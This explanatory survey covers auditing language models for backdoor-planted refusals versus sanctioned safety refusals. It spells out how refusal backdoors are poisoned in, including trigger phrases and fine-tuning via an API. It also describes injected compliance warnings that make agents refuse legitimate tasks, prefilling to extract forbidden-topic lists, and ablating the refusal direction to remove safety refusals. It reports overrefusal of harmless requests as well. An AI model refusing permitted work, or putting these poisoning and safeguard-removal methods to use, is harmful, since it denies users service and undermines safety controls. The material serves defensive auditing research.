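# Can inspection of a language model's activations tell planted refusals from legitimate safety refusals?

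## Planted refusals, sanctioned refusals and what an auditor can see

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to decline some requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. Security researchers have shown that other people can also train refusals into a model, and can hide them so that they appear only when a prompt contains a certain phrase or touches on a certain subject. An auditor looking for hidden refusals can question the model or examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers do not yet know how well examining activations can distinguish a hidden refusal from one the developer wanted.

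Suppose a user asks a chat model how to poison someone and make the death look natural, and the model replies that it cannot help. Another user asks for a French translation of a sentence about the nice weather and gets the same reply, because someone has trained the model to refuse whenever it sees a trigger phrase that appears in the middle of that sentence. Without the phrase, the model translates the sentence. The weather sentence is an illustration from *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026).

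The refusal to help with poisoning is a *sanctioned refusal*, meaning that the developer or operator responsible for the model intended it and would acknowledge it. The refused translation is a *planted refusal*, meaning that someone trained it into the model without the authority of the people responsible for the model's behaviour, and usually without their knowledge. The definitions depend only on permission, so a company can sanction a silly refusal and an attacker could plant one that many people would applaud.

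Many refusals fit neither definition. Safety-trained models tend to decline some harmless questions, which is usually called *overrefusal*. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to models learning to associate refusal with harmless wording in harmful training examples. Nobody planted or wanted these refusals, and an auditor should expect to find many of them.

### Phrases and topics

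A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a trigger is present. A *refusal trigger* is anything in the input that sets off a refusal, whether an exact phrase, a topic or a context. A phrase trigger is a fixed string, such as the nonsense word "BadMagic", which an auditor could in principle find by trying different strings.

A topic trigger has no fixed wording. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, covering both fixed-wording and topic triggers. They trained one group on "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and similar names, then tested the backdoor with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In another group, the trigger was any discussion of a particular famous person. The backdoors suppress refusals, slant the model's tone or make it misclassify harmful prompts.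 None plants a refusal, but the same triggers would work for that too. A planted refusal on a topic would be harder to recognise than one on a nonsense word, because developers also define many of their sanctioned refusals by topic. If a model declines every question about one politician, the cause might be company policy or an attacker's training data.

### How someone plants a refusal

The attacker collects ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, inserts the trigger into some of them, and replaces the answers to those with a refusal. The untouched examples matter as much as the poisoned ones. Without them the model could learn to refuse everything, and somebody would notice. In symbols, training searches for the weights θ that minimise

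L_clean(θ) + λ · L_backdoor(θ)

where L_clean measures how far the model's answers to untouched prompts stray from the normal answers, L_backdoor measures how far its answers to triggered prompts stray from the refusal, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, turned this recipe into a standard test called "targeted refusal". They drew 500 training and 200 test instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, and fine-tuned (further trained) four chat models with five trigger schemes. The planted reply apologises and adds "I do not have the capability to follow the given instruction". On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the trigger "BadMagic" had an *attack success rate* (the share of triggered prompts on which a backdoor produces its intended behaviour) of 94.5%, and the model gave the refusal on 2.5% of prompts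 without the trigger. Averaged over the five schemes, the success rate ranged from about 82% to 90% across the four models, and no scheme produced the refusal on more than 3.5% of prompts without its trigger. The phrase "Current year: 2024" was less reliable, with a success rate of 93% on one model and between 45% and 58% on the others. The benchmark also lists a "topic" trigger, which inserts the fixed words "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction, so its results are evidence about phrases rather than topics.

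The low rates without a trigger make the benchmark look better than it is, because the test instructions came from the same everyday collection. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that the original training data often made models give the planted sentence to harmful requests that contained no trigger. When such a model declines to explain bomb-making, the refusal may come partly from the backdoor and partly from safety training, so a comparison of planted and sanctioned refusals based on the original data may not fully separate the two. Kim and colleagues repaired the data by adding ordinary answers to harmless requests, safe refusals of harmful requests, and triggered copies of the harmful requests that kept their original safe refusals. The repaired set has 3,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned.

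Developers can come close to this recipe by accident. In an experiment described in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a stock refusal statement preceded a training answer only when the question contained a chosen keyword. Both the statement's consistent phrasing and its link to particular words affected how often models wrongly refused.

Researchers use a fixed refusal mostly because it lets them count refusals by matching text. The "over-refusal attack" in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) produced models that refused harmless questions, including ones absent from the training data, and gave specific reasons. The wording of a planted refusal can also change when it passes from one model to another. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examined student models trained to imitate a backdoored teacher's output probabilities. Some of the students' triggered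 refusals were generic safety boilerplate, and others pretended not to understand the question. In 14 of 60 refusals from one group of small students, the reply named the trigger as the problem, which would help an auditor identify it.

### Who would do this, and what it costs

Li and colleagues classify targeted refusal as a form of denial of service, an attack that keeps people from using a service they are entitled to. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, describe such an attack as involving three parties: a server that runs the model, a user, and an attacker who wants the user's requests rejected. The attacker might be an insider on the development team, a third-party fine-tuning company, or someone who offers a poisoned dataset for download. Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who trains a backdoored model privately and publishes it on a site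 such as Hugging Face, where others adopt it in good faith.

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and 20 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 refuse 77.8% of safe test prompts and GPT-4o refuse 12.5%. The trigger was the bland sentence "Please answer the question following the instruction". They attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reasoning, but this is a conjecture. Both models are now old.

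The trigger still has to reach the model. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that an ally of the attacker sets off from those that an honest user sets off unknowingly. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker inserts the trigger sentence into the prompt template stored in the victim's software, so every request includes it. The attacker doesn't have to insert a topic trigger, because people who care about the topic supply it themselves.

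The immediate harm to users is that the model refuses to do their work. Zhang and colleagues warn of economic losses and harm to public health where finance or health care depends on the model, though they argue this without measuring it. A refusal is also harder to recognize as a fault than an outage is, because the user sees a polite safety message and may well blame the wording of the question.

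Two related problems are easy to confuse with planted refusals. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses "denial of service" to mean a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, so success against it does not establish success against planted refusals. An attacker can also cause refusals without changing the model. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, placed false compliance warnings in material read by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The warnings made Google's Gemini 3 Flash fail 9.8% of 51 legitimate tasks that it otherwise completed. Adding an instruction to put caution first raised that to 86.3%. The model's weights did not change, so an audit for planted refusals would correctly find nothing.

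### Terms for looking inside a model

A *representation-level audit* examines a model's weights or activations, not just its answers. Weights are the fixed numbers set by training. *Activations* are the temporary numbers the model computes from those weights and a particular prompt, so the weather sentence produces different activations with the trigger than without it, even though the weights are the same.

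The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, which every layer reads from and adds to. This is the *residual stream*. For layer ℓ,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other positions and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. At the last word of the weather sentence, for example, one layer might add information about the request for French and a later one might add a signal that the trigger has appeared.

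A *direction* is a line through the space of such vectors. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations over each of two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. For example, the average for triggered prompts minus the average for ordinary prompts gives a candidate backdoor direction. The *refusal direction* is one that reduces refusals when removed and causes them when added. *Steering* adds a direction d to the activations (h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength). *Ablation* removes the activations' component along d (h′ = h − (h·d)d, for d of length one). If ablating a direction makes the model translate the weather sentence after all, the direction played some part in the refusal.

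A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. One trained on a hundred triggered and a hundred clean prompts might estimate whether a new prompt contains the trigger. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained to split an activation into a much longer list of *features*, each with its own direction and only a few active at a time. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' models, the two features that controlled a planted bias responded to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. *Model diffing* compares the internals of two models to find differences between them. Auditors often compare the suspect model with a *clean reference model*, a version they believe to be free of the planted behaviour. An auditor might run the weather sentence through both and list the features that differ most.

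Researchers usually score a detector by *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case, such as a triggered prompt, above a random negative one, such as a clean prompt. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score depends on which negatives are in the test, so a probe could reach 0.9 at telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones and still flag every legitimate safety refusal.

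### Three questions

An auditor examining a suspicious refusal has to find out whether the input contains a trigger, something that makes the model refuse when it would otherwise answer. If it does, the auditor also has to identify the trigger and find out whether it was authorised.

Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. Abnormal activations may suggest that a trigger exists without revealing its wording. *Trigger reconstruction*, the search for an unknown input that activates a backdoor, is a separate and harder task. The removal method of Kim and colleagues requires a known trigger, so it can be used only after that task is done.

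Inspecting a model's weights or activations does not show whether a refusal was authorised. Mahmoud and colleagues' test set includes a model that declines to answer unless the prompt contains a password. They reasonably count this as a backdoor, since they built it as one. But a company could build the same restriction for paying customers, with the same training data and, in principle, the same weights. An auditor who recovered the password and traced the refusal to a handful of features would still not know who had ordered it, because weights contain no record of permission. Xiao makes a related point that whether an agent is right to hold back depends on the authority of the evidence for a risk, as well as on the risk.

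### What the auditor has to work with

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds weights and activations, and outside-the-box access may add code, documentation, training data and internal test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. In its account, the model's owner typically has everything, a company that deploys someone else's model has logs and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and an outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs.

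Someone who downloads an open-weight model fits none of these well, because they have the full weights but no training history. Hughes and colleagues treat that as the realistic case and call it unrealistic to assume a clean reference model. This is a serious objection to methods that need one, though it may not rule them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes checkpoint histories, the saved versions of a model from earlier in its training, among the materials an auditor might receive. The auditor would still have to establish whether an earlier checkpoint is clean.

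| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Listing what the model refuses | Inputs and outputs only |
| Measuring the refusal direction | Weights; prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers |
| Finding the reason for a refusal in the activations | Weights; prompts that the auditor already knows to be harmful or harmless |
| Training a probe for planted refusals | Weights; labelled examples, which in practice means known triggers or purpose-built backdoored models |
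| Comparing features with a clean reference | Weights of both models and a suitable SAE; also triggered prompts, in the method of Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Reconstructing a trigger | Weights and a behaviour to search for, in the setting of Hughes and colleagues |
| Removing a known backdoor | Weights and the trigger, but no clean model or training data, in the method of Kim and colleagues |
| Deciding whether a refusal was authorised | The developer's policy, system prompts and training records |

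Training data would be the most direct evidence of planting because it would contain the poisoned pairs, but Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted them. An auditor should also check that the refusal comes from the model. As Zhang and colleagues describe, many services screen conversations with a separate classifier such as Llama Guard, and a rejection from that classifier does not appear in the main model's activations. A system prompt can also produce a refusal. An auditor should therefore start by trying to reproduce the refusal with no filter or system prompt.

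## Listing what a model refuses before looking inside it

To inspect the activations behind a refusal, an auditor needs a prompt that triggers it. Finding a refusal direction also requires prompts that the model answers, for comparison. If all the refused prompts are about weapons and all the answered ones are about cooking, the resulting direction may represent weapons rather than refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem about its own refusal directions and checks the prompts used to find them. The prompts covered 18 subject areas. The largest, violence and weapons, made up 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all 11 categories of refusal. A single topic is therefore unlikely to explain the directions. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model has no such set of prompts and has to start by finding out what the model refuses.

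### Asking the model

The easiest way to list what a model refuses is to ask it. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons and fraud. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B was correct 80.0% of the time, and most of its errors were predicted refusals that didn't happen. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Some models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-5.2, for example, gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

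Safety training commonly covers each of Gondil's topics. A planted refusal could easily be harder for a model to predict, since an attacker has no reason to include training examples that describe it. A model's reports about its own refusals are therefore leads that the auditor still has to test individually.

### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, automated both the asking and the testing. Their Iterated Prefill Crawler relies on *prefilling*, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting the model continue from there. A model that would decline to list its forbidden topics will often carry on with a list that seems to have begun already. The crawler works as follows:

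1. It asks the model to explain "a sensitive topic" and starts the answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". With a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, these words go at the start of the working.
2. It keeps the first ten items that the model lists, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
3. It translates any Chinese items into English and drops those too close in meaning to items it already has. A separate model turns each item into a vector that represents its meaning, and the crawler compares the vectors. Rager and colleagues chose the cut-off using 154 pairs that they had labelled by hand.
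4. It has the model write six requests for help with each remaining item, then submits those requests. If the model declines to write or to answer at least three of the six, the item counts as refused.
5. It adds the refused items to its pool, picks one at random as the next starting point, and repeats the cycle. At the end, a language model groups the items into topics.

The fourth step matters most because a model forced to continue a list will add items whether or not it refuses them. Rager and colleagues first tested each item with a stock question, "What do you think of [topic]?" This worked for fraud and misinformation but missed refusals that depend on how the user asks, such as refusals of incomplete requests or of questions about the model's personal preferences. They caught these by having the model write realistic requests.

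The paper tests the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model with public safety training data covering 36 topics. The abstract reports that the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83% given elsewhere. On this model, the crawler improved very little on repeatedly asking the model what it refuses, without prefilling, which found 28 topics with fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic in the harm-related categories, and both missed unusual ones such as requests to share a dream.

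The crawler did much better on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason. Plain questioning found refusals on the usual harmful topics but missed those on Chinese politics. The crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and China's political system, all of which Llama-3.3-70B would discuss. This difference suggests that the refusals came from DeepSeek's training, but it does not show that anyone intended them. Rager and colleagues say that telling deliberate training from accidental generalisation would require the training data.

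An auditor could also find candidates by looking for blank reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1-70B usually produced when it refused. In a sample of 300 responses, half of them refusals, 96% of the refusals had blank reasoning, but only 60% of the responses with blank reasoning were refusals. The others included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed official Chinese positions. Forcing the reasoning to be blank on 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals, so blank reasoning is mostly a symptom of refusal rather than a cause.

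The search company Perplexity had retrained this model to remove the censorship and released the result as R1-1776. Rager and colleagues crawled a copy compressed to 8-bit weights and found that it refused ten groups of topics. The uncompressed 16-bit version refused none of them. Perplexity's public service was running the compressed version, a problem the company had fixed by April 8, 2025. An auditor should therefore crawl the exact version that users get. The case also complicates the question of permission, because DeepSeek may well have wanted these refusals, Perplexity had publicly disowned them, and no attacker was involved.

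The crawler needs an interface that allows prefilling. Rager and colleagues could crawl Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic's interface allowed prefilling, while the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefilling, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). An auditor who has the weights can still start the model's answer with any text.

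### Changing one detail at a time

A crawl might return "protests" as a refused topic without showing which part of a request about protests triggers the refusal. The auditor can narrow this down with matched prompts, changing only one detail of the request and checking whether the model still refuses.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used this method on ten models. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, covering 18 policy topics such as pensions and online speech. Within each topic, they varied whether the citizen wants help organising other people or with a solo piece of research or writing, whether the citizen sides with or against the government, and whether the setting is China, a foreign democracy or an invented place (2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216). Only two city names and the word for the government change between settings. Everything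 requested is lawful and nonviolent. Twelve further requests with no political content, such as one about a charity book drive, show how the models treat organising in general.

The table gives the share of English-language political requests that the models openly refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
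| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The averages include an outlier, ByteDance's Doubao, which refused 61.1% of the requests set in foreign democracies, while the other three Chinese models refused between 11% and 13%.

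The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests for solo work (59.7% against 32.6%). The difference held even for people who supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). In requests without politics, organising raised the refusal rate by only about 8 percentage points. An auditor who recorded the refused topic as "criticism of the government" would have missed much of this pattern.

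Overall refusal rates were far less informative. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with non-political ones of similar severity, the gap between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points wider on the political ones. But a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

None of these results identifies a planted refusal. The US models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so sensitivity to a country's name is weak evidence of an attacker or of a government's policy. Liu and colleagues could not separate deliberate restrictions from side effects of safety training or from the influence of the training data. They also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, so some refusals may not have come from the models.

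Changing the task while keeping the content also helps show what triggers a refusal. When the researchers asked the Chinese models only to classify how far each request involved organising people, three of them always complied. Doubao refused 61 of 72 times when the request concerned political organising in China, and only once on all the other requests. Its refusals evidently depend on the content, even when the user isn't asking for help with the activity.

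When Liu and colleagues put the requests to the Chinese models in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 percentage points to 18. This was partly because 23% of the political answers in Chinese deflected the request or gave heavily qualified help without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting those answers as unhelpful widened the gap to 32 points. The Chinese-language figures are based on preliminary coding by two AI reviewers, though a human check of 480 English responses agreed closely with the AI labels. An audit that counts only open refusals would miss these evasive and partial answers, and it would miss more over time if other models follow Alibaba's Qwen, whose open refusals on political topics have fallen across generations. The auditor should record such answers separately.

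Matched prompts are also better for internal measurements, but they don't fully isolate the refusal. If the auditor subtracts the activations for a request about Lyon from those for the same request about Wuhan, the difference reflects both the refusal and whatever the model represents about China. Pairs that change the country but not the outcome, such as two requests that the model answers, would help the auditor estimate how much of the difference is due to the country.

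### The reasons a model gives

The record also includes the wording of each refusal, although wording can mislead. Attackers in published experiments usually train the model to refuse with a fixed sentence, but older models also use fixed sentences for ordinary safety refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 refusals that GPT-4o gave without a reason were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

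A model's explanation for refusing can occasionally reveal the trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 1.7-billion-parameter students of a backdoored teacher named the trigger in 5 of 16 refusals for "BadMagic", 6 of 30 for the number 19152 and 3 of 14 for 86465. One student declined to write a database query because "BadMagic" was not valid syntax. Another, asked for the best countries to visit with "19152" inserted into the sentence, suggested that the user had mistyped a year.

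The samples are small, and the study trained most of its models only once. The students also learned the backdoor indirectly, from their teachers. The teachers, which had trained on the planted sentence itself, repeated it almost word for word and gave no clue to the trigger. Even when a student named the trigger, its reply could pass for a sensible complaint about a typing error, and other students treated harmless tasks such as forecasting sales as sensitive.

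An auditor can check a model's stated reason for refusing with a matched prompt, which is the same request without the item the model cited. In the study, the students answered the same prompts once the trigger was removed. The measured refusal rate also depends on the scoring method. A search for the exact planted sentence found no refusals in any student, while a language model acting as judge found them in up to 85.5% of triggered prompts.

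### What the list misses

These methods all depend on someone, or the model itself, coming up with the right kind of request. A crawler moves from one sensitive topic to related ones, and "BadMagic" is not related to any of them. The model is also unlikely to include the word in the six requests it writes to test a topic. Matched prompts help only once the auditor has a refusal to work from, or at least a guess about which detail to change.

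A phrase backdoor can also leave almost no trace in a model's ordinary output. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, teachers that refused nearly every triggered prompt generated text and number sequences. Student models trained on these sequences refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.2% for models without this training. If training on thousands of a teacher's answers does not pass on the backdoor, an auditor reading a similar sample is unlikely to notice it.

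A crawler is more likely to find a planted refusal on a topic than one triggered by a rare phrase, because it might reach the topic through related topics. This remains untested, as Rager and colleagues did not crawl any model with a known backdoor. They also warn that the method finds only behaviour that a model can describe, and a model may consistently refuse a topic without listing it as forbidden. To find a rare trigger phrase, the auditor needs to use the model's weights to search for inputs that cause a refusal.

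## Measuring the refusal direction that different refusals share

An auditor with a list of refused and answered prompts can examine the model's activations, usually by measuring the refusal direction first. Researchers developed the standard procedure on safety refusals, such as refusals to help with a burglary, so it may not work as well on a planted refusal to translate a sentence about the weather.

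### The original procedure

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They collected 128 harmful instructions, such as how to break into a secured location, and 128 harmless ones, such as describing two benefits of going to college. They held back another 32 of each for choosing between candidate directions. The procedure has four steps:

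1. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at each layer, at the few formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but has not written anything.
2. For each layer and token position, average the activations over the harmful prompts (μ) and over the harmless prompts (ν). The difference, μ − ν, is a candidate direction. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it yields 160 candidates.
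3. Test each candidate on the held-back prompts, using the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Choose the candidate whose ablation lowers this probability most on harmful prompts. Exclude any that fail to induce refusals when added, that noticeably change the model's predictions on harmless prompts when ablated, or that come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might do no more than block the word "I".
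4. Divide the chosen candidate by its length to get r, a direction of length one.

Arditi and colleagues ablate r (x′ = x − (x·r)r) at every layer and token, so the model cannot represent anything along it. They also steer the model by adding a multiple of r (x′ = x + αr) at every token, but only in the layer that r came from. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α towards answering. They set α to the distance between the two averages.

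Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating r sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Editing the weights so that no layer can write along r has the same effect as ablation, and the edit cost less than $5 in compute for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited models scored about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

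System prompts made a large difference in the Llama-2 family. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% when given its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The edited Qwen 7B complied with between 75% and 79% either way. An auditor who leaves a system prompt in place could therefore wrongly conclude that a refusal does not depend on r.

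These models are old now, and the procedure has a weakness that matters for planted refusals. All the refused prompts were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so r could represent harm as well as refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger". When they added the direction to Google's open model Gemma 7B and asked for the health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

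### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have only two coordinates, the first measuring how close the model is to refusing and the second how harmful the request seems. An ordinary prompt is at (0, 0), a request for help with a poisoning that the model refuses for safety reasons is at (5, 4), and the weather sentence with its planted trigger is at (5, 0).

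The refusal coordinate is 5 in both refusals, so it cannot tell them apart. But the standard procedure does not measure that coordinate on its own. It subtracts the ordinary prompt from the safety refusal and scales the result to length one:

r = (5, 4) / √41 ≈ (0.78, 0.62)

The planted trigger moves the weather sentence from (0, 0) to (5, 0), a shift along (1, 0). The similarity between two directions is usually given as a *cosine*, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the cosine is 0.78.

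To ablate r from the planted refusal, the auditor finds the refusal's component along r, which is 5 × 0.78 ≈ 3.90, and subtracts 3.90 × r, or about (3.05, 2.44). This leaves about (1.95, −2.44).

| Prompt | Position (refusal, harm) | Component along r | Position after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Safety refusal | (5, 4) | 6.40 | (0, 0) |
| Planted refusal | (5, 0) | 3.90 | (1.95, −2.44) |

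Ablation removes the safety refusal completely but leaves 39% of the planted one, because r points partly towards harm. Whether the model still refuses the translation depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 it would refuse, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the planted refusal uses a separate mechanism, even though this model has only one refusal coordinate. The harm coordinate also drops below that of an ordinary prompt, a side effect of the measurement that is unrelated to the weather.

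The component along r is smaller for the planted refusal (3.90) than for the safety refusal (6.40) only because their harm coordinates differ. An auditor could not rely on it to identify planted refusals. If a company had trained the same model to decline tax questions, those sanctioned refusals would also sit at (5, 0) and would get the same score as the planted one.

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by comparing harmful prompts the model refuses with harmful prompts it answers. In the example, (5, 4) − (0, 4) = (5, 0), which is the pure refusal direction. Real prompts never match this closely, because the harmful requests a model answers are probably milder or more disguised than those it refuses.

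### More than one direction

Averaging produces one direction per layer and position, so it doesn't show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others by starting from a random vector and adjusting it by gradient descent to meet three goals. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

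They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone of N dimensions contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. A two-dimensional cone is like the wedge between the hands of a clock at three o'clock. For the wedge to count as a refusal cone, every direction in it has to control refusal, as well as the two edges. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by sampling 256 directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried, although the weakest directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

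Many directions could still act through the same mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers can mix directions that start out separate. When the researchers ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for pairs in which ablating either direction leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together made the model answer more harmful requests, and ablating four had a larger effect than ablating the direction found by averaging. This is good evidence for several partly separate mechanisms, though the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers.

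Such a search could also find directions that can force a refusal but the model never uses. To check one direction the search found, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for strings of text that would suppress it when added to a harmful request. The strings they found made the model comply 36% of the time, so ordinary input can at least affect that direction.

The models in this study had no known backdoors, so an auditor who finds a second refusal direction in a suspect model has found something common in safety-trained models.

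The number of directions that refusal activations spread across also depends on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank of these activations, a measure of that spread, and weaken attacks that ablate a single direction. Published backdoor experiments usually plant one fixed sentence, so their planted refusals may spread across fewer directions than those of an attacker who varied the wording.

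The refusal direction can also vary by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions did not. At layer 30, where the researchers measured the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to it (cosine −0.01). The refusal signal in Bashkir peaked at around layers 35 to 40, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a refusal signal that forms at another layer.

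### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, applies the averaging method to 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Seven categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares safety refusals with another kind, refusals for lack of knowledge.

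In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between refusal directions for different categories varied widely, and about a third were between 0.4 and 0.6. The cosine was 0.92 between the directions for crime and hate speech, and −0.06 between the direction for incomplete requests and one drawn from a test of overrefusal. Directions from separate samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 or higher, so sampling noise does not explain the differences. Most of the directions share the same answered prompts, which probably makes them look more alike than they are.

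Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, except that the one for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. That description fits best at high strengths, where the directions have little room to differ because Gemma refuses nearly every prompt. At a medium strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% with some directions to 82% with the one for professional advice.

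The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limitations as an AI. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was not a person and could not act in the real world. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals were on the grounds that the request was unclear.

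The worked example reproduces this pattern if we add a third coordinate for missing information and put a safety refusal at (5, 4, 0) and a refusal of an incomplete request at (5, 0, 4). The cosine between the two shifts is 25/41, or about 0.61, even though both move the refusal coordinate by the same amount. Adding either shift causes a refusal, and the other coordinates could affect the explanation the model gives. The sparse autoencoder results also fit this two-part structure. At layer 20 of Gemma, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered prompts. As with the cosines, the shared pool of answered prompts may account for some of this overlap.

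Ablation showed larger differences between categories. Joad and colleagues removed a direction based on safety refusals and tested each category on 47 prompts that Gemma had originally refused. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety and policy category, but still refused 34% to 45% in each of the four others. Llama and Qwen refused 11% to 49% in the same four categories, but their prompts were also chosen by Gemma's refusals, not by whether those models had refused them, so these figures do not show how much refusal the ablation removed. Joad and colleagues take the remaining refusals as evidence of additional components. The worked example suggests that refusals could also remain because the safety direction is an impure measure of a component that all the categories share.

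They also looked for one direction that would work across all the categories. The main results table lists success rates of 81.1% for Gemma, 87.1% for Qwen and 69.5% for Llama, for a direction described as an even mixture of the 11 categories. According to the appendix, however, these figures came from other recipes. The Gemma and Llama figures are the best of five attempts with a recipe that also selected short questions and crisp refusals, and the Qwen figure comes from a fixed set of prompts from one dataset. The plain mixture with three prompts per category reversed an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 35% in Qwen and 38% in Llama. Most single-category directions did worse than this, which is still evidence of a common component, but the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

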